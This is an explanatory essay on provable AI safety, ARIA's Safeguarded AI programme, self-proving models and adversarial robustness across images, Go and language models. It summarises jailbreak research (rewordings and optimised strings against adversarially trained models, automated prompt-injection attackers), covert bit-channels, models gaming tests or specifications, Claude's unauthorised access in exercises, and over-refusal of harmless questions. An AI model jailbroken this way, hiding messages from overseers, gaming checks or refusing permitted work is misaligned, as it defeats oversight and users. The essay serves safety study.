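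Dalrymple and colleagues also reply that the scenarios that worry people most involve an AI system that can carry out complicated plans reliably. If such a system is possible, they argue, a sufficiently accurate world model should be possible too. But a gatekeeper has to be right about every plan it approves, using a model that people can check, while an attacker has to predict the results of only one plan and can choose one whose results are easy to predict.

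Hatfield-Dodds (2024), in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, argues that a proof based on a world model only shifts the problem to showing that the model matches reality. He maintains the software-testing tool Hypothesis and likes formal verification, but he would rather people spent the effort asking directly what could go wrong. He also considers proofs about a large model's weights hopeless. Ammann mostly agrees with him about the weights but replies that guaranteed safe AI doesn't require such proofs.

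Dalrymple and colleagues reply that every safety method makes assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. Moving the problem can help, as it did when the email agent's security came to depend on a permission check instead of a language model. But this works only if the new problem is easier to inspect than the old one, and a model of human biology may not be.

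The two sides disagree most concretely about biology, because some supporters want machines that make DNA to come with proofs that they can't make anything dangerous. Dickson thinks that predicting a virus's effects would require simulating an entire human body. Hatfield-Dodds says that proving a sequence is safe for humans would take roughly a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Ammann replies that it is enough to prove a sufficient condition for safety, such as that none of a virus's proteins can get it into a human cell, because the virus then cannot infect anyone. To check this, researchers would model how each viral protein interacts with each protein on the cell's surface, within a tiny patch of membrane. The rule would also forbid some useful gene therapies.

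Ammann's condition is much easier to check than a whole-body simulation, though she agrees that her full scheme is beyond current capabilities. The condition also covers only infections of people, so it wouldn't rule out a crop disease.

In a comment on Ammann's post, Steve Omohundro, a co-author of the original paper, described a simpler design in which the machine makes only sequences on a list approved by a biosafety board. The proof then only has to show that the machine follows the list and that nobody can tamper with it, which requires no biology. The board makes the biological judgements instead, and researchers have to wait for its approval before making a new sequence.

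Errors in a world model also accumulate over time. Suppose a verifier has proved a plan safe for n steps, and the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that the plan is then safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If ε is one in a thousand, this lower bound is 90% for 100 steps but only 37% for 1,000.

Dickson expects guarantees to last only for short periods. Ammann thinks even short guarantees would be useful, because the system could switch to a safe backup whenever the verifier failed to approve the next period in time. That works for a car with good brakes, but many tasks have no safe backup, which also limits other runtime checks.

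In the comments on Ammann's post, Hatfield-Dodds wrote that runtime monitoring is an excellent idea but would be pointless if there really were a guarantee. Even a real guarantee can rest on assumptions, though, and a monitor can detect when one stops holding, such as when a dry road becomes icy. His remark is still a fair complaint about the word "guaranteed", which readers can easily take to mean an unconditional promise.

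### Putting limits on human behavior

Many plans require a world model that includes people. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that anyone could build a model of human behavior that is both accurate and understandable, since an accurate one would be an artificial general intelligence. They suggest specifying a set of possible actions for each person and requiring the plan to be safe whichever of those actions people take.

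Assuming the worst about the environment can be sound but wasteful. Suppose a town has 10,000 homes, and the main fuse in each allows 14 kilowatts. A grid that can supply 140 megawatts will cope whatever people switch on. But if the town normally uses 20 megawatts at its peak, the guarantee requires seven times that capacity. Engineers can plan for much less if they assume that people act independently, because total demand then stays close to its average. That assumption fails if everyone boils a kettle at half-time in a televised match, or if an attacker takes control of thousands of heaters.

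A model that allows every possible reader reaction to written advice can't provide a useful guarantee. Under that model, any sentence could lead some reader to do something terrible, so the gatekeeper would have to block every sentence. A useful model has to rule out some reactions, and somebody has to justify ruling them out.

Ammann concedes much of this. She doesn't think the approach suits chatbots, or problems that depend on what particular individuals do. She recommends it for well-understood systems such as electrical grids and supply chains. But she also says the approach is meant to contain AI systems that might be able to exploit human psychology. One commenter asked her how anyone could produce a sound over-approximation of human psychology.

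The post proposes limiting how much the AI system can express. Suppose a task has exactly one correct answer, and the system has to prove both that its answer is correct and that no other answer is. The system can then only give that answer or decline, so its response carries at most one bit. If 1,024 plans were acceptable, its choice among them could carry a hidden message of ten bits, because 2¹⁰ is 1,024. Where uniqueness is too hard to prove, Ammann would accept a limit on the number of bits.

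Another commenter turned this proposal into a model of people, which assumes that nobody can be manipulated with fewer than N bits and that people stop using the system before it has sent that many. The commenter admitted that nobody knows a safe value for N. A thousand bits in one minute may be more dangerous than a thousand spread over a year, and the system could send extra information through the timing of its answers.

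Hatfield-Dodds called the claim that useful sound over-approximations are feasible "risible". He called the whole agenda "vaporware" and asked for a demonstration. Another commenter thought this unfair, because the paper was less than a year old and funded projects were under way.

The disagreement is partly about scope. The fuse example shows that sound limits on behavior exist where physical equipment enforces them. Nobody in the exchange offered a comparable limit on how people respond to open-ended text, which makes up much of what people use AI for. The commenter who asked about psychology also asked what share of economically valuable work would remain if the AI could do only tasks with provably unique answers, but the post gives no estimate.

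### ARIA's change of course

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has been developing these ideas since 2024 through its Safeguarded AI programme. According to ARIA's *Funded projects*, the programme's budget is £59 million. Dalrymple directed it at first, and Ammann directs it now. The original plan was to show that AI could do valuable work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees. ARIA hoped this would help build a consensus that powerful AI should operate only through gatekeepers.

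In November 2025, when ARIA was about to choose a team to develop specialised AI for the gatekeeper approach, it changed the plan and stopped the selection. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that each of the last four or five leading models had been more capable than he had expected. He now thought that general-purpose models would soon have many of the necessary skills anyway, and that ARIA would probably have rejected every applicant.

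The programme's new thesis, Ammann's *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), says that the £18 million intended for this work went to tools for mathematical modelling and verification. Its second reason for the change is that timely international consensus on gatekeepers has become "less likely". The programme now aims to make society more resilient, starting with verified software for cybersecurity.

ARIA still funds research on world models. One active project, at Oxford, concerns the formal certification of AI agents in the world. Another is co-led by Ekaterina Komendantskaya, who also worked on the vancomycin proof. But the programme's first practical tests will be in software, which is much easier to model than a power grid or a human body.

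ARIA's *Safeguarded AI: Cybersecurity* (2026), a £20 million call for proposals, gives the argument for this choice. An attack over a network consists entirely of bits, so if a program provably stays within a correct specification whatever bits arrive, the attack has nothing to exploit. Hatfield-Dodds's objection is weaker here because engineers build computers to behave like a simple mathematical model, although Spectre and Meltdown showed that computers don't always behave that way.

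The argument leaves out attacks that deceive employees, tamper with suppliers' products, exploit a misconfigured system or use physical signals. ARIA estimates that attacks that don't rely on deception or compromised suppliers account for 30–40% of the cost of cyberattacks. Even if proofs stopped all of these attacks, other defences would still be needed against the attacks that cause most of the cost. Claude's unauthorised access to real organisations during security exercises also began with a misconfiguration, which a proof about the software would not have prevented.

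Hatfield-Dodds supports using AI to develop verified software, but he doesn't consider it a substitute for work on AI safety. Secure software makes it harder for a hostile AI system to attack a power station, or for a thief to steal a model's weights, but it doesn't stop an AI system from misleading its users.

### AI-written proofs of software

ARIA's plan depends on AI making proofs much less work than they were for seL4. The CompCert compiler, which ARIA also cites, took six person-years and roughly 100,000 lines of proof. ARIA expects each funded team to have two to four people and gives them six weeks to build and verify a component, which is about a third of a person-year for a team of three. In the seventh week, an independent red team that has had full access to the work attacks the component. In the eighth, the builders study the results and choose a new target. Each team can budget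 up to £200,000 for computing per cycle.

As evidence that AI can do this, ARIA cites a 2025 benchmark by Bursuc and colleagues. They gave general-purpose language models 12,504 formal specifications in three programming languages designed for proofs, and asked them to write a program for each and prove that it met the specification. The models succeeded on 82% of the tasks in Dafny, 44% in Verus and 27% in Lean. Part of the difference is probably that Dafny's built-in solver fills in many proof steps, while Lean usually requires the author to supply more of them.

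These rates are probably out of date. The AI-written proofs in Dongol's study of prompt injection and in the refutations of the exponential-time hypothesis are more recent. They are impressive, but they concern mathematics and simplified agents. Production software is harder in other ways, because it changes often and its parts depend on one another. If a program had 1,000 parts, a success rate of 82% would leave about 180 unproved, probably the hardest ones.

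The hardware under the software may not have a formal description either. According to ARIA, manufacturers usually describe a processor's instructions in hundreds of pages of prose. Ambiguities in that prose become apparent when two processors behave differently.

A proof checker makes it unnecessary to trust the AI that writes a proof. It also helps in training because, as Dalrymple notes, a model rewarded for passing tests may learn to exploit gaps in them, and cheating this way is much harder when the model has to prove that its program works in every case.

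Attackers benefit from AI progress too. ARIA reports that Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser in two weeks, and that Mozilla, which makes the browser, rated 14 of them high-severity. Claude Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Defenders can use the same models to find and fix flaws, but without a proof they have to find every serious flaw before an attacker does.

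### Models that prove each answer correct

Developers can also train a model to prove each of its answers. Noga Amit, Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues call such systems *self-proving models*. *Neural Interactive Proofs* (2024) describes these models as proving to a fixed, hand-designed verifier that their outputs are correct.

Suppose the question is to find the largest number that divides both 1,071 and 462. The model answers 21 and adds a proof:

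21 = 7 × 462 − 3 × 1,071.

The verifier checks that 21 divides both numbers, then checks the equation. Any number that divides both 462 and 1,071 also divides the right-hand side, which equals 21, so it can't be larger than 21. The answer is therefore correct. If the model had answered 7, which also divides both numbers, it could not have produced a valid proof, because every such combination of the two numbers is a multiple of 21.

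A sound verifier accepts only correct answers, so the user can rely on any answer it accepts, even one from a hostile model. Training affects only how often the model produces an answer with a valid proof.

For harder problems, the verifier can ask the model random follow-up questions. If a model with a wrong answer has at most a 50% chance of passing each round of questions, its chance of passing 20 independent rounds is less than one in a million. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) proposes "doubly-efficient interactive proofs" as a route to scalable AI safety. In these proofs, the prover does only moderately more work than solving the problem would take, and the verifier does far less.

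All these methods need a verifier that can recognise a valid proof of a correct answer. Such a verifier is easy to write for a common divisor, but nobody has written one for the question of which job a person should take. *Neural Interactive Proofs* studies learned verifiers. These could extend the approach to tasks for which people can't write a verifier, but they also add a neural network to the trusted base.

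### The burden on the specification

When a program checks every step of a proof, the remaining errors are mostly in the specification and the assumptions. Suppose the specification for a sorting program requires only that the output be in order. A program that always returns an empty list meets this requirement, and the proof checker will accept a proof that it does. A human programmer is unlikely to write such a program, but an AI system rewarded for finished proofs may write it because it is so easy to verify.

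Adding a second requirement, that the output contain exactly the same items as the input, corrects the sorting specification. It is much harder to tell when a firewall's list of requirements is complete. Dalrymple and colleagues warn that a rule which works well in normal situations can fail once a system optimises for it. A more capable AI system can therefore require a more accurate specification, even though it also makes proofs easier to produce.

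ARIA expects this problem. Ammann's thesis says that as verification scales up, people will need to audit the specifications and surrounding assumptions most carefully. The programme is therefore funding tools that look for unusual cases, counterexamples and hidden assumptions. For the same reason, ARIA wants a red team to attack software that already has a proof. If the attack succeeds, the fault probably lies in the specification, the threat model or the trusted base, and the builders can correct it in the next cycle.

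Users also need to know that a proof applies to the system they are using. Dickson doubts that anyone could confirm this for a physical machine, which might have a manufacturing defect or a secret backdoor. Ammann suggests using cryptography to tie each proof to a particular system. The cryptography and the hardware then become part of the trusted base.

Some specifications also require a moral judgement. In an appendix, Dalrymple and colleagues sketch a definition of harm that gives every outcome a value between 0 and 1 and sets a default value for the situation. An action causes harm if it leads to an outcome worse than the default, and some other action would have led to a better one.

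Suppose an AI system prescribes a drug that leaves a patient's health at 0.7, when the best available drug would have raised it to 0.9 and no treatment would have left it at 0.4. The system harmed the patient if the outcome is compared with the best available care, but not if it is compared with no treatment. One kind of specification in Ammann's thesis limits the probability of a harmful outcome compared with doing nothing, so a gatekeeper that used this baseline could approve the weaker drug. A proof can show that the system meets whichever standard people choose, but they first have to decide what care the patient is owed.

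## Does robustness to strong adversaries carry over to weaker ones?

In cryptography, a system designed to withstand a very capable adversary usually handles milder conditions too, and Shlegeris counted this among the reasons for assuming the worst. Designers often expect the same of AI systems, but whether it holds depends on what makes one adversary stronger than another, and in experiments so far it often has not held.

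### When the strong case includes the weak one

Let S contain everything the strong adversary can do and W everything the weak one can do, and let L(x) be the loss when the adversary does x. If every action in W is also in S, then

largest L(x) for x in W ≤ largest L(x) for x in S.

The worst action in W is also in S, so the maximum over S is at least as large as the maximum over W. The bound also covers someone who picks actions from W at random or by mistake, because an average cannot exceed the maximum. The guarantee for the salary file therefore covers a colleague's clumsy request as well as an expert's attack.

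A proof of robustness against one attacker always covers another who has less knowledge of the system or less time, provided both have access to the same inputs. The stronger attacker could ignore the extra knowledge or stop early, so they can do anything the weaker one can. But "stronger" often means more skilled or better informed, and a less skilled person may be able to do things the stronger attacker can't. For example, a cleaner in the building can unplug a server that an expert hacker on another continent can only reach remotely.

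Even when the condition holds, the bound may be poor. Every unaltered image lies inside the region that certified training protects, so a classifier's ordinary accuracy can't be lower than its certified accuracy. But both can be far below the ordinary accuracy of a network without certified training, as they were for the CIFAR-10 networks.

The argument also needs a true upper bound over S. A system that has survived every strong attack somebody tried doesn't have one.

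### Five machines

In distributed computing, preparing a system for worse faults doesn't always prepare it for milder ones. Suppose five machines keep copies of a company's accounts and must agree on the order of payments. Messages can arrive late, so no machine can tell whether another has crashed or is just slow. The protocol therefore can't wait for all five to answer, and acts once a certain number of them, its *quorum*, agree.

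If machines fail only by crashing, a quorum of three out of five is enough. Any two such quorums share at least one machine, and that machine won't approve two conflicting orders. The protocol also keeps working after two crashes, because three machines remain.

A malicious machine can send some machines its approval of one order and send others its approval of a different order. A protocol that tolerates one such machine needs any two quorums to share at least two members, so that at least one shared member is honest. Among five machines, two groups of three may share only one member, so the quorum has to be four, which guarantees at least three shared members. The protocol therefore stalls after two crashes, because only three machines remain.

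In general, a protocol of this kind needs 2f + 1 machines to tolerate f crashes and 3f + 1 to tolerate f malicious faults, so five machines can tolerate two crashes but only one malicious fault. The inclusion argument still holds for equal numbers of faults. A malicious machine can stop responding, just as a crashed one does, so a protocol that tolerates one malicious machine also tolerates one crash. But one malicious machine can't make a second machine crash, so tolerating one malicious machine doesn't guarantee tolerating two crashes.

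Whether this counts as a failure depends on the specification. If the machines must never approve conflicting orders, the stalled protocol still complies, because it approves nothing. If payments must go through, the protocol has failed in conditions the simpler one would have handled.

### Training against a search

Machine-learning researchers usually can't work out the worst thing an adversary might do, so they let a search program stand in for the adversary. *Adversarial training* tries to solve

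min over θ of the average, over examples (x, y), of max over δ in Δ of L(θ, x + δ, y).

θ stands for the model's weights, x for an input, y for the correct answer and δ for a change from the allowed set Δ. The inner step searches for the change that most worsens the model's performance. The outer step adjusts the weights to improve performance on the changed inputs. The search then repeats with the new weights.

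The inner step is meant to find the highest loss around each training example. Nobody can compute that maximum for a large network, so the search typically starts from a random change to the example and adjusts it over a limited number of steps to raise the loss. The result is a lower bound on the worst loss, and training reduces this bound. The measured loss may fall because fewer harmful changes exist, or because this particular search is less able to find those that remain.

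A failed search for inputs that fool a network therefore doesn't by itself prove that the network is robust. *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (Ortiz-Jiménez, Modas and colleagues, 2020) reports that most image networks keep their answer under heavy random noise, yet for virtually any picture some barely visible change fools them. Someone who searched by adding random noise would wrongly conclude that the network was robust.

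A better search gives a better estimate of robustness, but only for the amount of effort spent on the search. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026) compared two versions of a language model that the same attack broke about equally often within ten steps. The attacker needed about 11 trillion more arithmetic operations to reach a fixed level of risk on one version than on the other, a difference the success rates did not show.

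*Position* (2025), a paper arguing that certified robustness does not yet make models secure, describes a cycle of attacks and defences. Adversarial training stopped single-step attacks, so researchers developed multi-step ones. A later defence against those was also broken. Each defence targeted particular attacks and typically gave little protection against others.

### Image classifiers

*Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types* (Kang, Sun and colleagues, 2019) tested whether an image classifier's robustness to one attack carries over to another. Each network was trained on photographs from 100 ImageNet classes, against one type of change up to some maximum size. The networks were then tested against 32 attacks, which covered five types of change at six or seven sizes each. One type limited how far each colour value could move, another limited the straight-line distance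 between the original picture and the altered one, and a third warped the picture as if it were printed on rubber.

Kang and colleagues found that training networks against large warps made them more resistant to large warps but less resistant to every other type of attack. They could see this only because they varied how large a change each attack could make. If a tester tries each type of attack at only one size, one type can look stronger than another just because it was allowed a larger change.

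Training against distance-limited changes worked better. The resulting networks were slightly less accurate under per-value attacks than networks trained for those attacks, but more accurate under all the other types. Geometry may partly explain this. Each picture has 150,528 colour values, on a scale from 0 to 255. If every value moves by 8, the straight-line distance is 8 × √150,528, or about 3,100. The largest distance limit in the experiment was 4,800, which allows every change of up to 8 per value. But even a distance limit of 300 allows one value to change from 0 to 255, which a limit of 8 per value forbids.

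A proof for distances up to 4,800 would therefore have covered the per-value changes too. Adversarial training doesn't provide such a proof, so the accuracy still had to be measured.

### Changes that nobody intended

*Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) tested 204 ImageNet models in 213 conditions to check whether networks hardened against attacks also cope with natural changes in the data, which have no adversary behind them.

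Models that do well on the standard test pictures usually do well on new ones too, so comparing scores on the new pictures would mostly show which models were better in general. Taori and colleagues therefore fitted a trend to models with no special robustness training. A model's *effective robustness* is its accuracy on the new pictures minus the accuracy the trend predicts. If models that get 80% on the standard pictures usually get 70% on the new ones, a model that gets 80% and 73% has an effective robustness of 3 points.

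ImageNetV2 is a set of new pictures collected by repeating the procedure that produced the original test set. Across models with special training or extra data, resistance to adversarial attacks had almost no correlation (−0.05) with effective robustness on these pictures. The correlation was a little higher (0.24) for resistance to artificial noise, blur and simulated weather.

This is unsurprising given the inclusion argument. Adversarial training covered only tiny changes to the training images, and a new photograph of a different chair differs from all of them by more than that.

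Adversarial training did help with neighbouring frames of a video, which differ much less. Adversarially trained models were on average 6.7 points above the trend on one video collection and 4.9 on another. But they had started with lower accuracy, and among models of one common design, they were still less accurate than their ordinary counterparts, by 8.5 points on the first collection and 0.7 on the second.

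Robustness occasionally carried over to changes outside the set a model had trained on. On a collection of paintings, sculptures and other renditions of familiar objects, one adversarially trained model was 22.7 points above the trend and 5.7 points more accurate than the model it was based on. Nobody could have guaranteed that result in advance from the changes used in training.

Only training on larger and more varied image datasets helped with several natural shifts, though not reliably. In the best case, it reduced the drop in accuracy on ImageNetV2 from 8.6 points to 7.5, but another model trained on about 300 times the usual amount of data did no better than the trend.

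### How resistance to attack can make a model worse

Adversarial training can also worsen a model's performance in milder conditions. *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness* (Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi, 2022) explains this with a model that can use both core features, which determine the answer, and spurious features, which tend to accompany it.

Suppose a classifier recognises boats from two measurements, the shape of the object and the background. In the training pictures, both equal 1 whenever there is a boat. The classifier's score is a weighted sum of the two, so a boat scores 1 whether all the weight is on the shape or half is on each.

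An adversary who can move the measurements by a straight-line distance of ε can lower the score by ε times the length of the weight vector. That length is 1 when all the weight is on the shape, and √(0.5² + 0.5²), or about 0.71, when the weight is split evenly between shape and background. Splitting the weight makes the classifier harder to attack, so adversarial training favors it. In a photo of a boat on a lawn, however, the background measurement is −1. The classifier that uses only shape still gives a score of 1, while the one that splits the weight gives 0.

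The result depends on the adversary's limits. If the adversary can move each measurement by ε separately, the score falls by ε times the sum of the weights, which is 1 in both cases. Splitting the weight then doesn't help, unless the background measurement has a larger scale and is therefore harder to disturb.

Moayeri and colleagues looked for the same pattern in 20 adversarially trained networks. In one test, they pasted objects onto new backgrounds, taken either from pictures of the same class or from random ones. With random backgrounds, one network trained against distance-limited changes lost 18.9% of its accuracy, compared with 9.7% for an ordinary network of the same design. Nine of the ten networks trained against distance-limited changes depended on backgrounds more than their ordinary counterparts did, compared with only five of the ten trained against per-value changes, which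 fits the theory.

The networks also did worse than their lower overall accuracy would predict on photographs of household objects in unfamiliar places and at odd angles. They showed no such extra loss under noise and blur, which affect the object and the background alike, so a developer who tested only with noise and blur would have missed the problem.

### What happened in Go

The inclusion argument seems to apply better to the board game Go, because every player has the same legal moves. A strategy proved to win against every legal sequence of moves would beat both weak and strong players. Nobody has such a proof for the full-sized board. Instead, programs become superhuman by playing against themselves, so they train mostly on positions that come from strong play.

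*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) trained an opponent specifically to beat KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. The opponent was trained with less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo, and it won more than 97% of games against a superhuman version of the program. Yet it loses to human amateurs, whom KataGo beats. The three players therefore can't be ranked on a single scale of strength along which robustness could carry over.

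*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) then tested three defences. KataGo's developer had already added positions from the known attack to its training, and the improved program no longer lost to the original attacker. But when the researchers trained that attacker further against the improved program, the attacker's win rate rose from 0% to 92%. The extra training took 8% of the computing power used for the defence. The researchers also found a new kind of attack, which won 91% of games at a moderate level of search.

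In the second defence, the attacker and the defender took turns training for nine rounds. The final defender usually beat all the earlier attackers, but the last attacker won 90% of games against it after training with 26% of the defender's training compute. The attacker still won 42% when the defender spent far more time searching before each move. The third defence used a different type of neural network, in case the original design caused the weakness, but a retrained attacker won 78% of games against the new network.

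Most of the reliable attacks were variations on the first one. People find the variations easy to handle once they understand the idea, but the programs had to learn each of them almost separately. More search and more training helped somewhat by increasing the resources needed for an attack. Protecting against any fixed attack also took few resources, which gives Tseng and colleagues some hope that training on a large enough collection of attacks could eventually succeed.

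*When Actions Disappear* (2026) later studied simpler games, including small poker variants, with an adversary that removed some of the moves available to programs trained by self-play. No opponent in self-play could remove moves, so this adversary was outside the set the programs had trained against. In one family of poker games, removing well-chosen moves did 2.2 times as much damage as removing random ones in a game with 50 states and 4.8 times as much in one with 5,531. Further training did not let the programs recover.

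### Language models and simple rewordings

Language models trained against sophisticated attacks can fail against attacks that take little skill. For example, a model may refuse a harmful request with computer-optimised text attached, but comply when the user rewords the request or translates it into another language.

*Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* (Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues, 2026) traces this to two errors. Adversarial training searches near each prompt on a fixed list for the change that produces the highest loss, then minimises the average of those losses. Developers want to minimise the same average over all the prompts people might write, using the true worst loss near each. The first error is that the list may leave out whole ways of phrasing a request. The second is that the search may miss changes near a listed prompt that produce a higher loss.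 Most earlier methods worked on the second error.

Their remedy, *distributional adversarial training* (DAT), works on both. A generative model first writes varied, natural prompts that could lead to each known harmful answer. The usual search then looks for damaging changes around each prompt, and the model being trained learns to refuse.

They tested two fairly small, older models on 100 harmful requests. The table gives the share of requests for which an attack succeeded. The last column counts a request if any of five attacks succeeded.

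| Model | Training | Optimised text | Rewordings | Any of five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | No adversarial training | 39% | 98% | 100% |
| Llama-3-8B | CAT (search near fixed prompts) | 4% | 88% | 88% |
| Llama-3-8B | MixAT (two kinds of search) | 4% | 77% | 77% |
| Llama-3-8B | Generated prompts, no search | 20% | 23% | 88% |
| Llama-3-8B | DAT | 8% | 32% | 36% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | No adversarial training | 92% | 99% | 100% |
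| Qwen2.5-14B | CAT | 9% | 92% | 93% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | MixAT | 5% | 75% | 75% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | DAT | 5% | 14% | 18% |

On Llama, CAT reduced the success rate of optimised-text attacks by about 90%, but that of rewordings by only about 10%. The version trained on generated prompts without a search resisted most rewordings, but another attack still succeeded on 88% of the requests.

The prompts also had to be realistic. In a separate experiment, increasing the number of generated prompts for each harmful behavior from one to 16 reduced the success rate of rewordings from 54% to 22%. Training on 16 prompts that rarely produced the harmful answer resulted in a 61% success rate, higher than with a single effective prompt.

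Hu and colleagues prove a bound on the first error. If the absolute loss never exceeds M, and the generator's prompts differ from people's prompts by at most ε on average, the two risks differ by at most 2Mε, which is 0.1 when M = 1 and ε = 0.05. The bound makes the assumption that the prompts are similar explicit, but nobody can measure ε for every harmful request people might write. The theorem also assumes that the worst loss near each prompt is known, while in practice a search estimates it.

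Another reason for caution about the table is that the test was favourable to DAT. Its rewordings came from the same kind of generator as the training prompts, though for different harmful requests.

Akhondzadeh, Zargarbashi and Bojchevski (2026) later retested the released DAT models in *Adversarial Self-Distillation*. At least one attack succeeded on 47% of requests for Llama and 44% for Qwen, up from 36% and 18% in the original tests. Rewordings succeeded less often than before, and the increase came mainly from an attack that uses a second language model. That attack's success rate on Qwen rose from 0% to 35%, probably because the two teams ran it differently and allowed it different amounts of effort. The original 0% was therefore not an upper limit on the attack's success rate.

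The paper's own method trains a model under attack to respond as an unattacked copy of itself would. It reduced the combined success rate to 14% on Qwen, or to 1% when applied on top of DAT.

Like the stalled payment protocol, the new model met its safety requirement partly by doing less, which also affected users who weren't attacking it. It answered 31% of a set of harmless questions that sound dangerous, compared with 84% for the original Qwen model and 50% for the DAT version. It often reacted to words like "kill". When asked how to stop a computer program, it called the request inappropriate and then explained how to do it.

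Training on readable attacks protects less well against optimised strings. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) trained an attacking model and a defending model against each other, mainly on text that a person could read. On a Qwen model, the success rates of two readable attacks fell from 45.0% to 7.2% and from 48.8% to 10.0%, while that of optimised strings fell less, from 61.6% to 25.3%. An earlier defence did much worse against the readable attacks, at 37.2% and 40.3%, but slightly better against the strings, at 23.4%.

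Repeated rounds of attack and defence help with some attacks outside the training set. *CHASE* (2026) ran three rounds and measured average harm on five attacks it had not trained on. On a scale from 0 to 1, average harm fell from about 0.48 for the original model to 0.272, 0.162 and 0.115 after successive rounds. Each round reduced harm by less than the one before, and five attacks are a small sample of what people might try.

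### Widening the set and saying what it includes

The payment protocol can tolerate either kind of fault if the company buys a sixth machine. With a quorum of four, any two quorums share at least two machines, so one malicious machine can't mislead both. After two crashes, four machines remain, which is enough for a quorum. The extra machine is cheap, but the designer has to recognise two crashes as a separate case to know it is needed.

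Trained models need exposure to a larger variety of attacks, and finding those attacks takes most of the computing power. In the nine-round Go experiment, the attackers used 18 times as much as the defenders. Tseng and colleagues therefore suggest looking for ways to generate attacks with less computing power, training against a population of different strategies, and letting a deployed defender keep learning while someone tries to exploit it.

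OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) used a similar approach on a much larger scale, training an automated attacker against many different defending models at once, mainly to find prompt injections. A model trained on a fixed collection of attacks may learn to resist only the patterns in it. With a varied group of defenders, the attacker can't succeed just by learning one model's quirks. Training also rewarded the defenders for finishing their original tasks, which discourages them from resisting attacks by refusing everything.

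GPT-Red found working attacks in more test scenarios than human red-teamers, including situations unlike those in its training. OpenAI used it to train GPT-5.6, the company's most resistant model at the time. The paper describes this as the largest documented safety training run for a language model, but still calls robustness "far from solved".

Even GPT-Red can change only one tool's response, or a few unprotected files, in each task. An attacker who controls two of the websites an agent consults can do more than that without any of GPT-Red's skill. An agent that resists GPT-Red won't necessarily resist this attacker, though a developer could add the case to the training.

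Developers also have to account for ordinary use. More varied data helped models handle natural changes in images, and more natural prompts helped them handle rewordings, but developers still need to test under those conditions. They should report results separately for attacks, ordinary requests and harmless requests that sound dangerous, because a single average can hide a large drop in performance on one of them.

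Writing down which weaker adversaries the strong one includes shows which tests are still missing. The developers of an invoice-paying agent might state that their adversary can put anything into one document the agent reads. That covers a supplier's typing error, but not someone who alters both the invoice and the purchase record, or an employee who asks for the wrong payment. If the agent is protected by a rule enforced for every possible document, the typing error needs no separate argument. But if the protection comes from training against simulated fraudsters, someone still has to test typing errors, because a fraudster has little reason to make one.

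## Does worst-case design prevent rare failures?

A *rare failure* is one that is unlikely in ordinary use and that no adversary provoked, such as an agent paying the wrong amount because a supplier mistyped an invoice. Designers who prepare for an adversary usually hope to prevent rare failures too. A proof prevents them on the inputs it covers. Training against attacks offers much weaker assurance, so developers still have to measure or estimate how often the remaining failures occur.

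### A million queries a day

Suppose a model fails on one query in a million and answers a million queries a day. It then fails once a day on average. If the failures are independent, the chance of at least one on a given day is

1 − (1 − 10⁻⁶)^1,000,000 ≈ 63%,

and the chance of a whole week without any is about 1 in 1,100. Yet a tester who tried 10,000 such queries before release would have had a 99% chance of seeing no failure. This is why Dorman and Gillman (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, expect events that nobody observed during development to become prominent after release.

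The 63% figure assumes that failures are independent, but the average of one a day does not. Failures might instead come in bursts of 100, for instance when a news story leads many people to ask the same odd question. At the same average, a burst would come only about once every 100 days, so a month without failures would be weak evidence of safety.

The number of failures also depends on the definition of failure. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) multiplies each model's failure probability by the expected number of queries, using three definitions. The narrowest counts only harmful answers, a wider one adds any answer to a prompt the model should have refused, and the widest adds gibberish.

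### The share of inputs a proof covers

Let d be the share of inputs in ordinary use that a proof does not cover. The system can't fail on the covered inputs. Even if it fails on all the others,

failure rate ≤ d.

If a proof rules out failure on the inputs it covers, but a fraction d of inputs falls outside that coverage, failures can still occur. When d is one in 10,000, a million queries may still bring 100 failures. If the proof only limits the probability of failure on covered inputs to r, the overall failure rate is at most r + d. Lowering r from one in a million to one in a billion barely reduces this bound while d is still one in 10,000.

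The proof about the vancomycin device covers patients whose temperature is between 36.5 and 40 °C. Many people have a temperature slightly below 36.5 °C, so d, the share of cases outside the proof, could be substantial. The device can check the temperature before each dose and call a doctor if it is out of range. With that check, d is the share of cases that go to a doctor rather than a limit on the share that go wrong. Designers can add a similar check wherever a program can easily recognise the covered inputs and the system has a safe fallback.

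The email agent's proof covers every possible message, but if an administrator gives the agent's account the wrong permissions, the protection disappears for every message at once. If the chance of that mistake is one in 10,000 on any day, the agent could run for decades without a leak and then have a day when any message might cause one.

A search that finds no failures doesn't give a value for d, because even if it covered 10,000 attacks, nobody knows what share of ordinary inputs those attacks represent. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) points out that finding an input that causes a failure doesn't establish how often the failure happens either. The input may be a string of characters that no user would ever type.

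### Distance from an error and random noise

For images, there is a theorem that connects resistance to small changes with an ordinary error rate. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, applied it to pictures with random noise, where each pixel value shifts by a normally distributed amount with standard deviation s. Suppose at least half of the noisy versions of a picture are further than e from the nearest input that the network gets wrong. The error rate on the noisy versions is then at most

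Φ(−e/s),

where Φ is the normal distribution function. When e/s is 3, the limit is about 0.135%. Getting it down to one in a million takes an e/s of about 4.75.

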